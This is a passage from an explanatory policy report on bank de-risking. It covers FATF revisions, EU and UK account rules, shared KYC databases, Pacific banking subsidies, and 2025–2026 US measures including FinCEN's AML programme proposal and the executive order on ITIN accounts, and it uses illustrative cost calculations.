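The US Treasury's de-risking strategy of April 2023, which Congress had ordered in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, identified profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions and listed AML costs among the things that reduce it. The strategy changed no rules, but it recommended more consistent examinations and a study of how much notice banks give before closing an account.

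FATF's revisions carry more weight because countries have to write them into law. In 2016 FATF dropped its claim that charities were "particularly vulnerable", and in 2023 it revised its recommendation on them again. Countries should now identify which organisations are at risk and apply focused measures to those without disrupting the rest. In February 2025 FATF changed its central text on the risk-based approach. Controls must now be "proportionate" to risk rather than "commensurate" with it, and countries should encourage simpler checks for low-risk customers instead of merely allowing them.

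The 2025 change could reduce K for many accounts, but only after countries change their laws and examiners then change their habits. There is no good evidence yet on any of the three revisions. The best survey of American charities dates from 2016, the year of the first revision, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

### Duties to serve and duties to explain

The European Union went beyond guidance in 2014 with a directive that gives anyone living there legally, including asylum seekers, the right to a basic payment account. A bank that refuses without good reason breaks the law and can be penalised. But a bank must refuse if opening the account would break AML rules, so the right depends on the bank's own suspicions. In Britain, which kept a similar scheme after leaving the EU, some firms have turned down a large share of applicants. The right covers only consumers, so it doesn't help charities,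 money transfer operators or respondent banks.

In 2023 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, issued guidelines asking banks to consider limiting an account, for instance by blocking some foreign transfers, before refusing it. A limited account carries a smaller risk of a penalty for the bank, and the customer can still receive wages and pay rent. Fewer Dutch people with a non-European background reported discrimination in the second of the two surveys described earlier, but that is too little evidence to credit the guidelines with the drop.

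Britain has concentrated on account closures. For contracts that begin on or after 28 April 2026, a payment firm must give 90 days' notice instead of two months and explain its decision in some detail, with exceptions that include suspected serious crime. Barclays gave remittance firms 60 days in 2013, so this rule would have given them an extra month to find another bank. The explanation may help customers more than the extra month, because a customer who knows the reason can correct a mistake or complain. But British banks mostly cite financial crime or dormancy when they close accounts, so the exception for crime may cover many of the cases where a customer most needs an explanation.

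Suppose one in 20 dropped customers complains and each complaint costs the bank £800. Dropping a customer then costs the bank an average of £40 in complaints (D). That is enough to make it keep a personal account that loses £30 a year, but far too little to make it keep a correspondent account that falls $80,000 short.

American banks often don't explain their concerns to customers because they fear revealing a suspicious activity report. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), FinCEN and the bank regulators issued a joint statement on 2 September 2026 about what banks can tell customers. Banks may not reveal that a report exists, but they may discuss the facts and transactions behind it, ask where money came from, and tell a customer that a closure may relate to suspected fraud. The restaurant owner who deposits $8,000 every Monday could learn what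 worried her bank in time to show it her books. The statement didn't change the law, though, and banks face no penalty for still telling customers nothing.

### Cheaper checks

Correspondents that check the same respondent repeat much of each other's work. A shared customer-identity database, which bankers call a "know your customer" or KYC utility, holds one set of documents on the respondent's owners, licences and controls. SWIFT has run one for banks since 2014.

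Suppose five correspondents each spend $40,000 a year checking the same small bank. A shared file might cost $60,000 a year to maintain, or $12,000 each, and each correspondent might spend another $15,000 on its own review. K, the yearly cost to each correspondent of checking the bank, would fall to $27,000. The smaller bank in the earlier example, which brought in $30,000 and carried no risk of a penalty, would keep its account.

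Unclear rules can cancel this saving. Woodsome and colleagues found that regulators had not settled how far a bank may rely on someone else's checks, or who is liable if the shared information is wrong. A correspondent that repeats the whole check to be safe pays $40,000 for it plus $12,000 for its share of the database, so the account costs more than it would without the database.

They also recommended a standard questionnaire for money transfer operators and charities, and wider use of the legal entity identifier, a code that identifies a company the same way in every country. Including the code in payment messages would make it easier to tell apart firms with similar names. These ideas are sensible and probably help a little, but no published study seems to have tested whether respondent banks with a file in a shared database keep their accounts longer than those without one.

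The United States has also removed some small costs. In February 2026, FinCEN told banks they no longer had to collect the names of a business's owners each time it opened another account, a change that bankers strongly supported, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026). In November it prevented a new cost by withdrawing a 2020 plan to collect identifying information on much smaller foreign transfers, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports.

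Near the Mexican border, a FinCEN order has raised costs. It requires money service businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000, which similar firms elsewhere don't have to do. Morrison Foerster notes that FinCEN renewed the order in September 2026 until March 2027, but dropped California and Arizona and narrowed the remaining coverage from whole counties to specific ZIP codes.

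### Public money for Pacific banking

A government can also give a bank financial support to stay in a region. In 2025 Australia agreed to guarantee up to A$2 billion of the Pacific business of ANZ, one of Australia's four largest banks, and ANZ committed to staying in the region for ten years. The World Bank finances a project to strengthen the region's correspondent banking relationships, partly by arranging a fallback for countries that might lose their last correspondent bank.

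In theory, a subsidy of $80,000 a year would cover the shortfall on the island bank's account and secure $2 million in benefits for its users, 25 times the cost. It would close the gap whether the cause is low fees or expensive checks, so people wouldn't need to agree on why the correspondent wants to leave.

Australia can share ANZ's commercial risk, but it can't protect the bank from an American prosecution, and a board that fears a criminal case may pull out regardless of the subsidy. Other banks also learn from a subsidy that threatening to leave can bring in money. A government could reduce this problem by inviting several banks to bid for the contract, but few banks want to serve a country of 50,000 people.

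Nobody has published an evaluation of these arrangements, and they are too new for a good one. One sign of success would be several years in which no Pacific country lost its last dollar correspondent bank, although such losses were already rare. A fallback may also calm a market without anyone using it, as the emergency pilot that Britain planned for Somalia but never ran may have done. Its effect would then be very hard to measure.

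### The fair-banking order of August 2025

American politicians took up account closures under the name "debanking", mainly out of concern for conservatives and certain industries. On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025). It made dropping customers riskier for banks by telling regulators to look for banks that had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking" and to use fines or other measures against those that had broken the law.

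The order also gave regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk", the idea that a bank should worry about customers who might embarrass it, from their manuals. The concept allowed an examiner to criticise a bank for serving a lawful business without pointing to any likely crime or loss, so removing it should make it easier for banks to keep unpopular customers.

The definition of debanking covers restrictions based on political or religious beliefs, or on a lawful business that the bank disfavours "for political reasons". It does not mention nationality or region, and it leaves out most of the people discussed in the earlier sections. A New York bank that drops an island respondent bank because the account loses money is not debanking under this definition, nor is one that closes every money transfer operator's account for fear of a fine.

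Muslim charities have a stronger claim, because regulators had to search their own complaint records for unlawful debanking based on religion and refer unresolved cases to the Attorney General. But a bank would usually say it closed the account because of payments to Syria or Gaza, and the charity would have to show that this was a pretext.

A threat of fines for closing accounts should make banks more careful about how they close them. Banks could read each customer's file properly, or they could record "financial crime concerns" as the reason for every closure, which costs much less and is hard for an outsider to challenge.

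### FinCEN's plan to punish only serious failures

In April 2026, FinCEN issued the American proposal that bears most directly on de-risking. In the proposed rule, FinCEN (2026) acknowledges that a one-size-fits-all view of risk can lead banks to refuse entire categories of customers. Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, FinCEN already had to treat remittances and services for people with little access to banks as policy goals when it set standards.

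The proposal distinguishes between designing an AML programme and carrying it out. Suppose a bank's written procedures require staff to review alerts from currency exchanges within ten days. If staff reviewed three alerts late, that would be an isolated lapse, and FinCEN and the bank regulators normally couldn't take major action. If 70,000 alerts were waiting, as at TD Bank in 2018, the failure would be "significant or systemic" and the protection would not apply. It also wouldn't apply if the procedures were badly designed, or if the bank took on a new kind of customer without updating them.

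A bank regulator would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before most major actions and consider its views. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), auditors and examiners should not replace a bank's reasonable judgment of risk with their own. FinCEN's director would also consider whether a bank had given the police highly useful information. These changes are closer to what Takáts recommended than earlier policy was, because they reward useful reports and make a missed report less dangerous for the bank.

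Whether the proposal would save many accounts depends on which penalties bankers fear. The American bank in the example expects to lose $100,000 a year in penalties on the island account. It would break even at $20,000, so the proposal would save the account only if at least $80,000 of those penalties came from the lesser failings it would excuse. If the bank mainly fears a billion-dollar prosecution for deliberate wrongdoing, the proposal would change very little. It applies to FinCEN and the bank regulators, not to prosecutors or the officials who enforce sanctions.

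*FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, finds it unclear whether banks would change their programmes much, since existing guidance already tells them to match controls to risk. The proposed rule doesn't define what it means to carry out a programme "in all material respects", so regulators would decide what that requires. They can also enforce AML standards under other laws.

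The proposal would also shift effort from other customers to those banks consider high-risk. That should make a pensioner's account cheaper for a bank to keep. But the customers most exposed to de-risking are generally those labelled high-risk, and K could rise for them.

The Federal Reserve did not join the other bank regulators in April. On 7 July it proposed a matching rule, which would reserve major action for significant or systemic failures, Morrison Foerster reports. The Fed's position matters because a bank can't relax its controls while one of its regulators still applies the old standard.

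### Credit for using artificial intelligence

When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as artificial intelligence, that show its programme works. Orrick adds that a bank would face no extra regulatory risk just for adopting such tools, and that FinCEN accepts the tools may not suit smaller institutions. A large bank would therefore have a new reason to replace its screening rules with a model.

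This might help customers whom crude rules flag by mistake. FinCEN suggests in the proposed rule that new technology could discourage debanking and help banks reach people without accounts. The experiments described earlier only partly support this, because some models relied on country or occupation and none of the researchers measured account closures.

Under the proposal, the test is whether the technology makes the programme effective, and a bank could pass it without comparing closures between groups of customers. Regulators could ask for that comparison as a condition of the credit. They may instead ask for less testing, because FinCEN says it shares the industry's concerns about applying regulators' principles for managing model risk to AML. Lighter requirements would reduce costs, but they could also give banks one less chance to notice that a model treats one nationality more harshly.

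### New reasons to drop migrants' accounts

On 19 May 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14406, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (Federal Register, 2026). It concerns people without permission to work in the United States, and it singles out accounts opened with an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN). The tax authority issues ITINs to foreigners who need a tax number but can't get a Social Security number. Many holders may not work legally, but an ITIN doesn't show immigration status, and some visa holders' spouses also have one.

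Under the order, banks may treat an ITIN as a risk factor that calls for enhanced due diligence (closer checks than usual). On 5 June, FinCEN (2026) and three bank regulators issued an advisory that repeats this and lists warning signs. It mainly describes a payroll tax fraud in which a labour broker sets up a shell company and building contractors write it cheques for work it never did. The broker cashes the cheques, keeps 4 to 10 percent and pays the contractors' workers in cash, so nobody pays payroll tax. One such scheme cashed about $89 million in cheques and cost the government more than $38 million. Banks reported over $2.5 billion in suspicious activity of this type in 2025.

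Several of the warning signs describe the broker, such as a new company that receives cheques from many builders and then withdraws cash. Another describes a worker in farming, construction, domestic service, hospitality or staffing who opens an account with an ITIN and uses it for little besides sending money abroad. The hotel cleaner from the first example would fit this description exactly if she had an ITIN and opened an account to send her parents $200 a month.

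FinCEN warned that no single sign is proof, that no type of customer carries a uniform level of risk, and that the list creates no new obligations. But a bank can easily turn the sign into a monitoring rule, because it already records the identification number, the occupation and the foreign transfers. Considering the customer's whole situation, however, takes an investigator's time.

The invented figures below show what could happen to an account like the cleaner's if an enhanced review costs $40 a year and the April proposal halves the expected penalty.

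| Case | Fee income | Checks | Expected penalty | Bank's gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | $60 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Lower penalty only | $60 | $20 | $5 | $35 |
| Enhanced review only | $60 | $60 | $10 | −$10 |
| Both | $60 | $60 | $5 | −$5 |

It takes little to make a bank close a small account, because one review can cost more than a year's profit from it. The advisory may also raise the expected penalty for keeping these accounts, since an examiner could later ask why the bank had ignored a published warning. The fair-banking order would not protect the cleaner, because she would have lost her account over cost and immigration risk, not her beliefs.

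*Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks were relieved not to have to verify citizenship, but that it was unclear what examiners would now expect, especially of smaller banks. Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Advisory Raises Screening, Fair Banking Concerns* (2026) describes a fear that the order would turn banks into "immigration-adjacent screeners". Cautious banks tend to interpret vague expectations in the strictest way.

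On 17 November, FinCEN proposed to change the customer due diligence rule, which requires banks to identify the people who own or control a business customer. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains the three changes:

- The February relief from collecting the same owners' details again would become permanent.
- The rule would confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it.
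- Owners could no longer give an ITIN in place of a Social Security number.

The first change lowers K for ordinary businesses. The other two could make it harder for an immigrant who owns a cleaning firm or a food truck to open a business account, though an owner without a Social Security number could presumably still use a foreign passport. The changes apply only to the owners of business customers, so they would not affect the hotel cleaner's personal account. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, welcomed the proposal.

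WilmerHale advises banks to be careful, because Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine why they asked about immigration and whether they passed the answers on. A bank could therefore get into trouble now for asking too little or later for having asked too much, and the simplest way to avoid both risks is not to serve the customer.

### Which American measures are final

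The most important American changes had not taken effect by early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Likely effect on keeping a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-banking order, August 2025 | Signed | Makes some closures riskier, mainly those based on politics or religion |
| Relief on collecting owners' details, February 2026 | In force | Slightly cheaper checks on businesses |
| AML programme rule, April 2026 | Proposed | Lower expected penalty for minor failings |
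| Executive Order 14406, May 2026 | Signed | Greater caution about accounts opened with ITINs |
| Advisory on people without work permission, June 2026 | Issued, no new legal duties | Costlier checks on some migrants |
| Federal Reserve's matching rule, July 2026 | Proposed | Same as the April rule |
| Statement on what banks may tell customers, September 2026 | Issued, no change in law | Fewer mistaken closures, if banks use it |
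| Customer due diligence rule, November 2026 | Proposed, comments due 19 January 2027 | Mixed, and probably worse for some immigrant owners |

Morrison Foerster was still describing the April and July rules as proposals on 26 October. The changes in FinCEN's April rule would take effect 12 months after it issues a final version, so they would not apply to banks until late 2027 at the earliest. The June advisory already applies, so for at least a year banks will have the new warning about migrants without the proposed protection for honest mistakes.

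No one has published an evaluation of any measure in the table, but a regulator could start one now. The advisory names particular industries and one type of identification number, the ITIN, so the regulator could compare closures of ITIN accounts with closures of other small accounts before and after June 2026. If both rose equally, the advisory probably wasn't the reason.

### Would softer enforcement let in more laundering?

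Critics of softer enforcement can point to TD Bank, which left most of its transactions unmonitored while it expected little trouble and improved once it knew that investigators were looking. On the rough figures given earlier, skimping on AML made financial sense if the chance of a penalty was no more than about one in three. If a new rule cut that chance from 40 to 30 percent at a similar bank, its managers would have a financial reason to stop spending on AML. The Italian evidence also supports the critics, since inspections there led to more reports, and not only poor ones.

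The April proposal would not have excused TD Bank, because leaving that much unmonitored is a systemic failure by any reading. FinCEN also warns banks against "paper programs" that look complete but catch nobody, and says examiners would check whether a bank spends its resources as planned. It has continued to impose penalties. In August 2026, it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the main American AML law. The firm had already paid a penalty in an earlier case.

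Supporters of the change can also argue that strict enforcement leaves some crime undetected, because operators that lose their accounts may turn to cash couriers. A bank that stops writing up trivial alerts also has more time for serious ones. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured whether these gains outweigh the laundering that would be missed if banks feared enforcement less.

The reply is weakest on timing. TD Bank's backlog grew to 70,000 alerts over time, and its managers rejected new monitoring rules one by one for years. Each refusal could have passed for a minor decision about resources. If regulators must wait until such decisions add up to a systemic failure before taking major action, they will sometimes act after the money has gone. They could presumably still raise smaller problems privately, but a bank determined to save money may ignore criticism that carries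 no penalty. FinCEN has also permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, as Morrison Foerster notes. If a bank checks a shell company carelessly, there is therefore no national register against which the mistake could be caught.
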